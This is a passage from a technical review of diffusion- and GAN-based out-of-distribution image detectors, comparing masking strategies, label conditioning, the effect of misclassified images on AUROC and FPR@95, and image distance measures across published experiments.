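The unlabelled inpainting detector of Liu and colleagues, called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), makes several attempts for this reason. The name comes from a geometric picture in which ID images form a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Masking an image lifts it off its surface. A diffusion model trained only on ID images then maps it to the ID surface by filling the gap. An ID image should land close to where it started, and an OOD image should land further away because it started from a different surface.

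LMD divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hides every other square in a checkerboard pattern. For a CIFAR image, this hides 32 squares of 4 × 4 pixels. LMD fills the hidden squares much as RONIN does, but without a label. At each step, it restores the visible pixels with that step's level of noise, so the hidden and visible squares are equally noisy and the visible squares end up exactly as they were. The diffusion model needs no special training for inpainting.

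LMD repeats this ten times and swaps the hidden and visible squares after each attempt. Two attempts are enough to hide every part of the image once, so a feature that gives away an OOD image can't stay visible throughout. The score is the median perceptual distance between the input and the ten results:

$$S(x) = \operatorname{median}_{i=1,\dots,10}\ \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x'_i)$$

Taking the median of ten attempts limits the effect of chance. The model sometimes fills the gaps in an ID image badly or happens to match an OOD image well, but one such attempt hardly changes the median. In preliminary tests, the median worked better than the mean. More attempts almost always improved the AUROC, but the gains had levelled off by about the tenth.

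With CIFAR-10 as ID, LMD reached an AUROC of 99.2% against SVHN, the pair on which likelihood and plain reconstruction score far below chance. LPIPS explains part of this result, since squared pixel error on the same task gave 15.5%. Against CIFAR-100, LMD reached only 60.7%. A model trained on CIFAR-10 has learned the colours and textures of small photographs, which are probably enough to fill 4 × 4 gaps in a picture of a hamster. A simple feature distance, computed with a network pretrained on other images, scored 80.6% on that pair.

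On the reverse task, with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, LMD scored 91.4%, below an ordinary autoencoder's 98.1%. But LMD never failed as badly as the autoencoder did at detecting house numbers as OOD, and over twelve dataset pairs it had the highest average of the eight methods tested, 90.7% against 83.3% for the runner-up.

### Why the shape of the mask matters

Liu and colleagues compared six masks on three dataset pairs. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST's digits. The table gives AUROC, with the ID dataset named first.

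| Mask | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | MNIST, KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating checkerboard, 4 × 4 | 59.4% | 98.7% | 92.3% |
| Alternating checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 60.7% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Alternating checkerboard, 16 × 16 | 59.7% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Fixed checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Random patches, half the image | 59.1% | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| Central square, a quarter of the image | 57.0% | 97.8% | 47.9% |

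The central square does worst on all three pairs, although it hides only half as much as the checkerboards. The distance from each hidden pixel to the nearest visible one matters more than the hidden area. On a 32 × 32 image, nearly every pixel hidden by the 8 × 8 checkerboard is within two pixels of a visible one. The central square is 16 pixels wide, so the pixels in its middle are eight pixels from the nearest visible ones.

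For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose that the correlation between two pixels $k$ apart is $0.95^k$. The best linear prediction of a hidden pixel from one visible pixel at that distance then leaves a share $1 - 0.95^{2k}$ of its variance unexplained, which is 19% at two pixels and 56% at eight. With the central square, the model therefore has to predict much more of an ID image without good evidence, and many of its predictions will be wrong. On MNIST the square covers the middle of the digit, where most of the strokes are, and the AUROC drops to chance level.

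Large gaps do less harm when the ID images resemble one another. Liu and colleagues also tested LMD on 256 × 256 images, with celebrity faces as ID and ImageNet photographs as OOD. They used 100 images from each set and made one attempt per image. The 8 × 8 checkerboard reached 99.1%, and the 4 × 4 checkerboard and central square did slightly better. Faces have a predictable layout, so the model could restore a missing nose convincingly, and it added facial features to the middle of the OOD photographs.

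LMD performs poorly on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with every mask tested, with all six scores between 57.0% and 60.7%. Replacing the mask with noise, as DiffGuard does, doesn't help either. Liu and colleagues added noise up to the halfway point of the diffusion process and then removed it, which gave 60.0% against CIFAR-100 and 97.6% against SVHN.

### Position, and which pixels to compare

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *SR-OOD* that a network trained to return its input unchanged tends to learn to copy, which requires no knowledge of what the image shows. They therefore damage the image first, with a black rectangle or a reduction in resolution, and train a GAN-based network to repair it without labels. The table gives their AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID. LSUN and iSUN contain scene images.

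| Damage | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 74.6% |
| Black rectangle | 86.4% | 74.3% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Lower resolution | 94.6% | 96.0% | 84.2% | 92.7% |

The rectangle adds 16 points on house numbers but almost nothing on the other three datasets, while lowering the resolution helps on all four. A rectangle leaves the rest of the image at full detail, whereas lower resolution removes fine detail everywhere, so the network has no region it can simply copy. The comparison may overstate the benefit of both kinds of damage, because Sun and colleagues chose the exact setting by its AUROC on a validation set, which requires OOD examples.

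The rectangle's position hardly matters. Sun and colleagues moved its centre four and eight pixels from the centre of the image, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.4 points on any dataset. They explain that training with rectangles of many sizes and positions prevents copying in general. The network also redraws the entire picture from a compressed code, as MoodCat does, so the distance includes errors from both the visible and hidden regions.

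LMD restores the visible pixels exactly, so every error is in the hidden region. A detector can also leave the visible pixels out of the comparison. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) does this to find counterfeits of copy detection patterns, which are fine black-and-white patterns printed on products because copying degrades them. The diffusion model receives a scan of the print, the name of a printer and the original digital pattern with a checkerboard of squares hidden. It redraws the pattern twice, with the opposite squares hidden the second time, and the score is the average error on the hidden squares.

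| Mask | AUROC | Genuine prints rejected | Counterfeits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| One checkerboard | 97.1% | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Random patches | 96.3% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Two opposite checkerboards | 97.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% |

A single checkerboard mask misses almost ten times as many counterfeits as the pair of opposite checkerboards, probably because it leaves half of the pattern unchecked. The pair's advantage over no mask is less certain, since it is 0.7 points of AUROC and the 95% confidence interval for the pair's score runs from 95.9% to 98.8%. These counterfeits differ from genuine prints in print quality rather than in what they depict, so the result may not carry over to photographs of unknown objects.

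A detector can also combine several mask sizes instead of choosing one. In *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026) hide different shares of the same input, draw several random masks for each share, and average how improbable the hidden values are under the model. They apply this to tables and text, where the model scores each masked version in a single step. An image detector using inpainting would have to run the whole denoising process for every mask.

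### Why RONIN hides most of the object

By default, RONIN's mask covers 90% of the height and width of an object's box, or 81% of its area. Nguyen and colleagues varied the covered share from 25% to 100%, with OOD objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages.

| Share of the box hidden | MS-COCO AUROC | MS-COCO FPR@95 | OpenImages AUROC | OpenImages FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88.53% | 42.47% | 90.40% | 36.74% |
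| 50% | 89.39% | 34.23% | 92.45% | 23.91% |
| 75% | 90.43% | 30.10% | 92.41% | 21.74% |
| 80% | 91.32% | 25.80% | 93.84% | 17.74% |
| 90% | 91.53% | 25.57% | 92.46% | 19.57% |
| 100% | 91.61% | 29.68% | 92.61% | 20.29% |

The FPR@95 is lowest when the mask hides 80% to 90% of the box, and increasing the mask from 25% to 80% cuts false acceptances by a third to a half. The best mask size by AUROC depends on the dataset. On MS-COCO the AUROC is slightly higher with the whole box hidden, while on OpenImages it peaks at 80%. With only 400 images from each of these datasets, differences of a few tenths of a point between the largest masks don't mean much.

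Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two objects, a correctly labelled dog and an OOD object mislabelled "cow". A higher RONIN score means a closer match. With 25% hidden, the dog scored 0.73 and the mislabelled object 0.51, since both kept most of their original appearance. With everything hidden, the scores fell to 0.56 and 0.35. The gap was widest with 80% hidden, when the dog scored 0.65 and the mislabelled object 0.35.

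RONIN's percentage for this best mask is far larger than MoodCat's 10% to 30%, but it is a share of one object's box, while MoodCat's is a share of the whole image. If the box is 200 × 200 pixels in a 640 × 480 photograph, the default mask hides about 11% of the photograph. The road or meadow around the object stays unmasked, which helps the generator give the replacement a suitable size and lighting.

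However, RONIN has to hide much more of the object itself than MoodCat does, because RONIN's generator keeps every visible pixel. MoodCat passes even the visible part through its 128-number summary, so the label can change the whole picture. In RONIN, if a quarter of a deer's box is hidden, the deer's head and legs may remain, and the only convincing way to fill the gap is with more deer. The prompt "sheep" therefore has little influence until most of the animal is hidden.

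RONIN can also work with more of an ID object hidden, because regenerating a car in another colour affects its score less than it would affect a pixel comparison. The part of the score that compares the original object with the class name doesn't use the regenerated object, so the mask can't affect it. This probably helps explain why RONIN still works when the whole object is masked.

### Masking as a way to train features

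MOOD, a detector with a name similar to MoodCat's, also uses masks but does not regenerate the test image. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses masking only to pretrain MOOD's vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. During pretraining, the network receives images with some patches missing and predicts a code for each missing patch. At test time it receives the complete image, and the OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance of the image's features from those of the ID classes.

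Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier can learn shortcuts, such as a single pattern that separates two classes, while filling in missing patches requires knowledge of the whole image. In their experiments, replacing classification with masking as the pretraining task raised the average AUROC from 86.7% to 97.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID, from 98.5% to 99.7% with CIFAR-10, and from 98.8% to 98.9% with a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

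These scores depend on classification training as well as masking. After masked pretraining, MOOD trains the network to classify images, first from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then from the ID dataset. The table shows what each stage adds when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining only | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| Plus ImageNet-21k labels | 89.5% | 90.0% |
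| Plus CIFAR-10 labels | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| Plus both sets of labels | 99.8% | 99.4% |

MOOD scores far higher than LMD against CIFAR-100 (99.4% versus 60.7%), but we can't infer much from this about whether masking works better in training or at test time, because the two methods learned from very different data. LMD's generator was trained only on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, while MOOD's features come from millions of labelled photographs, whose thousands of categories probably include many of the CIFAR-100 classes that count as unknown in the test.

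## What the predicted label contributes

LMD uses no label and does poorly on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. MoodCat does much better on that pair. To measure how much of MoodCat's performance depends on the label, Yang and colleagues replaced its conditional GAN with an ordinary one that takes no label.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Label | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Yes | 89.57% | 41.95% |
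| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | No | 63.62% | 86.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.76% | 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | No | 52.48% | 96.74% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, the unlabelled version is barely better than guessing by AUROC and slightly worse than guessing by FPR@95, where guessing would score 95%. The labelled version's AUROC of 87.76% matches the version of MoodCat that used Tiny-ImageNet as extra training data. The appendix by Yang and colleagues reports 85.91% for the version without extra data. If the unlabelled version had no extra data either, the label added about 33 points on this pair instead of 35.

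Removing the label also affects the scorer. Its trained part learns from images generated with right and wrong labels, and a generator without labels can't produce the wrong-label examples. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. With labels but only LPIPS and DISTS as the scorer, MoodCat reached 74.78% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. If the unlabelled version also used only those two distances, losing the generator's label conditioning accounts for about 11 of the 26 points lost, and losing the trained part of the scorer accounts for the other 15.

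The trained scorer may not need the synthesis. It also receives the original image and the label, and some of its training examples pair an image with the wrong label, so it could learn to check the image against the label directly. Testing this would require a version of MoodCat that keeps the label but drops the synthesis, which the paper doesn't include.

### OOD images that look like the training data

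The label should matter most when nothing else distinguishes OOD images from ID ones. A generator that can redraw a CIFAR-10 cat without a label can probably redraw a CIFAR-100 hamster too, but conditioning it on the label "cat" should change the hamster's shape and face.

Yang and colleagues suggest that other detectors exploit the flat backgrounds in many of SVHN's house-number images. The energy score's AUROC falls from 92.08% on SVHN to 79.65% on CIFAR-100, while MoodCat's falls only from 92.99% to 89.88%. This fits the idea that the label helps most with similar-looking images. But Yang and colleagues removed the label only for the two CIFAR pairs, so we don't know how much less it matters on SVHN.

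The label seems to add much less to DiffGuard on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues compared it with DiffNB, which they describe as reconstructing the input by denoising it. Both used the same diffusion model. DiffGuard's AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, was 90.88%, and DiffNB's was 90.78%. They attribute DiffGuard's lead to semantic mismatch, but it is only 0.1 points.

DiffNB can do far better than unlabelled MoodCat partly because of how it compares images. DiffNB and DiffGuard both measure the difference between the protected classifier's logits for the input and for the regenerated image. The comparison therefore uses information about the classes, even if the generator adds none.

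### What misclassified images do to the AUROC

The label can also hurt detection, because the classifier gets some ID images wrong. AUROC is an average over ID images, so it splits exactly into two parts. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of ID images, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1 - a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for correctly classified ID images against OOD images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC for misclassified ID images against the same OOD images.

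Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, measured both parts for softmax confidence, with CIFAR-100 as ID and Tiny-ImageNet as OOD. The classifier labeled 73.28% of ID images correctly. $A_{\text{right}}$ was 84.69%, but $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 50.64%, so confidence separated misclassified ID images from OOD images barely better than chance. The formula gives $0.7328 \times 84.69 + 0.2672 \times 50.64 = 75.59$, which is the overall AUROC they report.

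They also trained less accurate versions of the classifier. Data augmentation and longer training raised the accuracy from 59.41% to 73.28% and the AUROC from 68.64% to 75.59%. By the formula, about 4.4 of the 7 points gained in AUROC come from having fewer misclassified images, and the remaining 2.5 come from better scores within each group.

### DiffGuard with a perfect classifier

Gao and colleagues tested DiffGuard with an oracle, a hypothetical perfect classifier that gives every ID image its true label and every OOD image a random one. They report the CIFAR-10 results in the main paper and the ImageNet results in *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD*.

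| ID dataset and generator | Classifier | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 90.88% | 49.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perfect | 98.43% | 7.53% |
| ImageNet, LDM | Real | 71.00% | 84.08% |
| ImageNet, LDM | Perfect | 96.56% | 18.71% |
| ImageNet, GDM | Real | 76.64% | 79.36% |
| ImageNet, GDM | Perfect | 89.67% | 48.67% |

The results show that DiffGuard's generators can produce a clear mismatch when the labels are favourable. Of the two ImageNet versions, GDM does better with labels from the real ResNet50, but LDM does better with perfect ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that GDM gains less from perfect labels because it still takes its gradient from ResNet50. If ResNet50 mistakes a husky for a malamute, the perfect classifier supplies the label "husky", but the gradient still comes from ResNet50. LDM doesn't use a classifier's gradient.

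Gao and colleagues conclude that DiffGuard can improve as classifiers become more accurate. It probably can, but these figures don't show by how much, because the experiment also replaces the labels of OOD images with random ones. A real classifier tends to choose a known class that resembles the input, such as "horse" for cattle, so the synthesis may stay close to the original. A random CIFAR-10 label is "horse" only one time in ten, and the other labels include "ship" and "truck". With ImageNet's thousand classes, a random label is even less likely to fit.

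A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes on ID images, but that is no reason to expect it to label OOD images at random. It might even choose the closest known class for them more often, which would make the synthesis harder to distinguish from the input.

The AUROC formula helps separate the effects of the two changes. Yang and colleagues list an accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet18, the architecture that DiffGuard protects there. If DiffGuard can't tell the misclassified 5% from OOD images, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%, and $A_{\text{right}}$ must be about 93.0% for the overall AUROC to be 90.88%. If correcting the labels made the misclassified images score as well as the other ID images, the AUROC would rise to about 93.0%. That would account for about 2 of the 7.6 points gained, and the random labels would account for the rest.

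Even if every misclassified ID image originally scored worse than every OOD image, correcting the labels would raise the AUROC only to 95.7%. As long as the corrected images score no better on average than the others, the random labels must add at least 2.8 points. The same calculation works for LDM on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues don't state their classifier's accuracy, but the standard pretrained ResNet50 correctly classifies about 76% of ImageNet's validation images. If $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%, correcting the ID labels raises the AUROC from 71.0% to about 77.6%, far below the 96.56% in the experiment.

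*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares other OOD detectors across 56 trained models. It finds that a basic level of accuracy generally helps detection, but that further accuracy gains from more sophisticated training don't always help and can make detection worse.

### A lower limit on FPR@95

Misclassified images can have a larger effect on FPR@95 than on AUROC. Suppose DiffGuard receives 100 ImageNet images and the ResNet50 labels 76 of them correctly. DiffGuard redraws the other 24 from a wrong label. To accept 95 images, as FPR@95 requires, it has to accept at least 19 of those 24, or about 79%, even if it accepts all 76 correctly labeled images.

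If the score can't tell a misclassified ID image from an OOD one, the same threshold also accepts at least 79% of OOD images. For a classifier that is right on $a$ per cent of ID images, with $a$ below 95, the limit is

$$\mathrm{FPR@95} \ge \frac{95 - a}{100 - a}$$

The limit falls to 50% at 90% accuracy and disappears at 95%. It rises if the detector also rejects some correctly classified images. For example, if the detector rejects 3 of the 76, it has to accept 22 of the 24 misclassified ones, or about 92%.

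DiffGuard's averages of 79.36% for GDM and 84.08% for LDM are close to the limit, so misclassified images plausibly cause much of the error. But GDM's FPR@95 is below 79% on iNaturalist (71.23%) and OpenImage-O (74.80%). On these datasets, the score must distinguish some misclassified ID images from OOD images, so the assumption doesn't hold exactly. The average is near the limit partly because FPR@95 is higher on Species and ImageNet-O.

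MoodCat's results depart further from the assumption. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its classifier is right on 76.65% of images, so the assumption would imply an FPR@95 of at least about 79%. The version without extra training data has an FPR@95 of only 54.31% against CIFAR-10, possibly because classifiers often confuse closely related classes. If the classifier labels an oak "maple", the synthesis may still look enough like the original for the detector to accept the image.

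The evidence from other scores is mixed. Cen and colleagues' $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 50.64% for softmax confidence almost exactly matches the assumption, but another score in the same comparison reached 64.36%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as ID, all the detectors tested were much better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. By contrast, *OpenMix* (2023) states that networks are typically more confident on misclassified ID images than on OOD images, which would let a confidence score separate them to some extent.

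The calculation also assumes that ID images are the positive class, which Gao and colleagues don't specify. If the threshold were instead set to catch 95% of OOD images, it would also reject about 95% of the 24 misclassified images. The limit on wrongly rejected ID images would then be only about 23%.

Misclassification can't explain all of DiffGuard's errors. The classifier is right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the lower limit that misclassification sets on FPR@95 is close to zero, but DiffGuard's FPR@95 is 49.08%. Many correctly classified images must therefore score as badly as OOD images, or many OOD images must regenerate well.

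### Whether rejecting a misclassified image is an error

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel presented misclassification detection and OOD detection as related problems and used softmax confidence for both. Later researchers mostly studied them separately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues for evaluating them together, because an operator wants to filter out wrong predictions whatever their cause. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) similarly defines the images to reject as those the deployed model cannot predict correctly.

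Under this definition, a detector is correct to reject an image of a cat that the classifier labels a dog. Adopting the definition can raise a detector's measured performance without changing the detector. When Cen and colleagues counted misclassified images as ones to reject, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 75.59% to 84.90%.

The 79% limit also disappears if the threshold has to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images rather than 95% of all ID images, a rule described in Averly and Chao's supplement. In the ImageNet example, the detector would then have to accept about 72 of the 76 correctly classified images and could reject all 24 misclassified ones.

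Whether the rejection is useful depends on what the operator does with the rejected images. In a safety check, a person can review the cat and correct its label. But for operators who use OOD detection to find new classes for further training, the cat is a false alarm, because the classifier already has a class for it.

The choice of definition can change which detector ranks higher. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared softmax confidence with the maximum logit. They collected 31,807 images of 637 classes from the same larger collection as ImageNet's thousand classes, to keep differences in style small. Averaged over 13 classifiers, the maximum logit was better at detecting new classes (AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%), but softmax confidence was better at detecting all wrong predictions (86.9% against 84.1%).

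The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically. The maximum logit did slightly better because it ranked misclassified ID images as more in-distribution, which made more wrong answers look trustworthy. A redrawing detector could improve its OOD score in the same way. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report how well their detectors find misclassified ID images, so we can't tell from their OOD results whether this happens.

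An operator can also use separate scores for the two problems. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rejection strategy must balance catching misclassified images against separating ID from OOD images, and recommends combining two scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each score its own threshold and accept an image only if it passes both. They evaluate the result by F1, which combines the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified with the share of ID images that are accepted and correctly classified.

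With CIFAR-100 as ID, softmax confidence alone reached an F1 of 67.42% on a mixture of ID and near-OOD images. Adding the best of the other scores raised it only to 67.67%. For far-OOD images, the best combination raised F1 from 57.03% to 59.16%. Adding a second score can't lower F1 here, because the thresholds are chosen to maximize F1 on the test images, and either one can be set so leniently that it has no effect.

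An operator has to choose the thresholds beforehand. In a separate experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose them using CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset and then tested on MNIST. The two scores together reached 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax confidence alone. Thresholds chosen on the test images would have given 31.9%.

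## Measuring the difference between the image and its synthesis

Suppose a detector hides the middle of a photograph of a dog, and the generator fills the gap using the label "dog". The original dog has its mouth closed and a brown patch over one eye, while the generated one has its mouth open and no patch. Both versions are consistent with the visible pixels and the label. The two images differ in thousands of pixel values, but both show a dog, so the detector should accept the input. If the input were a fox labelled "dog", the synthesis might differ from it in fewer pixels and still show a different animal. The detector needs a distance that is small for the dog and large for the fox.

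### Comparing pixels

Squared error averages $(x_i - x'_i)^2$ over all pixel values, so it heavily penalises correct details in the wrong place. Suppose a patch of fur consists of alternating dark and light pixels with values 0 and 1. If the synthesis shifts this pattern by one pixel, every pixel is wrong and the error is 1. A flat grey patch with value 0.5 contains no fur, but its error is only 0.25.

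The SSIM of two small patches is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ their covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. A uniform change in brightness affects only the terms with $\mu$, but the shifted stripes score almost −1, because one patch is dark wherever the other is light. The grey patch scores about 0, so SSIM also ranks it above the shifted stripes.

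SSIM also rates smooth patches as similar even when they are unrelated. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual $c_2$ is 0.0009. If two unrelated patches of equal brightness each have a standard deviation of 0.01, they score about 0.82. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they score only about 0.01. This again favours simple images such as house numbers.

### Comparing features

LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and compares the features at each position in several layers:

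$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\phi^l_{ij}(x) - \phi^l_{ij}(x')\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi^l_{ij}$ is the unit-length feature vector at position $(i, j)$ in layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Shifted stripes still produce "fine stripes" features in nearly the same places, so their LPIPS distance from the original can be smaller than that of a grey patch. But LPIPS compares the images position by position, so the distance grows if the dog's head moves to the other side of the gap.

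DISTS uses similar features but compares each feature map as a whole. One part of the distance compares the map's average value in the two images, which reflects texture. The other uses the covariance between the two maps, which reflects structure. The average doesn't depend on where a pattern occurs, so the generator can replace one patch of grass with another without increasing the distance much.

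The network SimCLRv2 learns contrastive features, which describe a whole image with a single list of numbers. It trains on pairs of altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different crops or colours, and learns to give the two versions similar features and different photographs different ones. The detector measures the angle between the features of the input and those of the synthesis. If the synthesis changes a dog's pose or colour only slightly, the angle should therefore be small.

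Liu and colleagues tested four of these distances with LMD, their inpainting detector that doesn't use labels. The table gives the AUROC, with the ID dataset named first.

| Distance | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | KMNIST, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 54.8% | 15.5% | 83.5% |
| SSIM | 62.4% | 32.9% | 92.2% |
| LPIPS | 60.7% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| SimCLRv2 features | 71.3% | 97.0% | 92.0% |

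On house numbers, the detector fails badly or works almost perfectly depending on the distance used. Squared error and SSIM both score below chance, as expected from their preference for smooth images. LPIPS is the safest choice across the three pairs, but on CIFAR-100 it does slightly worse than SSIM and much worse than SimCLRv2. Photographs of known and unknown classes share many textures on CIFAR-100, so features that describe the whole image may be more useful.

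SimCLRv2's advantage on CIFAR-100 doesn't show that regeneration helps. The simple feature distance that scored 80.6% on this pair also uses SimCLRv2 features, but it compares the input with the training images and needs no generator. Comparing the input with its inpainted version scored only 71.3%.

### Correcting for the background

A distance over the whole image can also be too small when the object fills little of it. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator, trained on churches, that redraws a picture of a bridge as a church. Most of the picture is background, which changes little, so the LPIPS distance can be smaller for the bridge than for a real church whose background is hard to reproduce.

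Their detector uses no label. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and removes it with a consistency model, a relative of the diffusion model that can go from a noisy image to a clean one in a single step. Let $P_a(x)$ be the result of doing this at noise level $a$. The score subtracts the distance that remains when the detector redraws an image that already looks in-distribution:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[d(x, P_b(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[d(x', P_b(x'))\right], \qquad x' = P_a(x)$$

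For the bridge, $x'$ is a church with roughly the same sky and water. Suppose the distance is 0.30 for the bridge and 0.22 for $x'$, while the corresponding distances for a real church are 0.35 and 0.34. The church would look more out-of-distribution than the bridge if we used only the first distance. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives a score of 0.08 for the bridge and 0.01 for the church.

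Choi and colleagues tested the correction with CIFAR-10 as ID. All images are 32 × 32 pixels, including those from ImageNet.

| Distance and method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, no correction | 96.6% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 71.8% |
| LPIPS, corrected | 98.6% | 76.0% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| LPIPS, corrected, several noise levels | 99.3% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| SSIM, corrected, several noise levels | 32.8% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
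| Generator's features, corrected, several noise levels | 91.7% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 81.5% |

The correction adds 9.3 points on CIFAR-100, where the backgrounds resemble the training data, but only 2.0 on the house numbers of SVHN. It doesn't make up for an unsuitable distance, since SSIM still fails on SVHN. The benefit also depends on the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the complete method reached only 57.7%, against 57.3% for LMD with the same kind of generator.

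The distance in the last row of the table replaces the ImageNet features of LPIPS with features from the consistency model itself, which was trained on CIFAR-10 images. It does worse than LPIPS on SVHN and CIFAR-100 but as well or better on the other two datasets. Much of the signal therefore seems not to need a separate pretrained network. LPIPS could still contribute indirectly, because consistency models can be trained with it as the loss.

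### Comparing the images inside the classifier

DiffGuard uses DISTS on ImageNet and the protected classifier's logits on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues explain in *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* that DISTS works better than squared error when the synthesis is brighter or darker than the input. They doubted that it would suit CIFAR-10, because DISTS and LPIPS both rely on features learned from ImageNet. The logits worked best on CIFAR-10 and also allowed a direct comparison with DiffNB. The mismatch with ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, since LPIPS works very well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

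Most harmless differences barely change the logits. A dog with its mouth open and one with its mouth closed should produce similar logits, even if thousands of pixels differ. But a logit distance can fail when the classifier is overconfident. If a teapot and a real frog both produce a strong "frog" logit and weak logits for everything else, the distance between them is close to zero, although the images look nothing alike.

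Fang and colleagues argue more generally against judging the synthesis by its visual similarity to the input. An ID photograph with unusual details may differ visibly from its synthesis, while an OOD photograph may share many textures with its own. Their detector, DDR, therefore compares the classifier's features and logits for the two images. The feature distance is

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{feat}} = \sqrt{(h - \hat{h})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \hat{h})}$$

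where $h$ and $\hat{h}$ are the feature vectors of the input and the synthesis, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features. A difference of 1 contributes 0.25 to the sum under the root if the training features have a variance of 4 in that direction, but 4 if the variance is 0.25. Unusual differences therefore count for more.

The second measure is the input's energy divided by the synthesis's energy. Energy is used here without its usual minus sign, so a higher energy means stronger support for the known classes. If the input has an energy of 8 and the synthesis 12, the ratio is 0.67. For an ID image, the two energies should be nearly equal, so the ratio should be close to 1.

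Each measure detects some out-of-distribution images that the other misses. In one example, the classifier's logits suggest that pages of text are a known class, such as a book cover, so the energy ratio misses them. The feature distance detects them because the generator redraws the pages as natural scenes. In another example, the generator turns a cockatiel into a hamster, and only the energy ratio detects the change.

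Before comparing the images, DDR also projects the synthesis's features and logits onto the main directions of variation in the training data, keeping 90% of the variance. Fang and colleagues tested these choices with ImageNet as the ID dataset and averaged the results over the four OOD datasets that DiffGuard used.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance only | 80.79% | 63.96% |
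| Energy ratio only | 71.80% | 77.12% |
| Both | 84.70% | 51.90% |
| Both, no projection | 80.51% | 62.09% |
| Both, projecting the input as well | 79.87% | 64.83% |
| Both, projecting only the input | 67.43% | 82.58% |

The projection adds 4.2 points, but only if it leaves the input alone. Fang and colleagues explain this as removing errors from the synthesis while keeping any sign of foreign content in the input. The formula suggests a further reason. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the coordinates of the input's and the synthesis's features, measured from the training average along direction $k$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the training variance in that direction. If the projection keeps the first $q$ directions, then

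$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{feat}}^2 = \sum_{k \le q} \frac{(a_k - b_k)^2}{\lambda_k} + \sum_{k > q} \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

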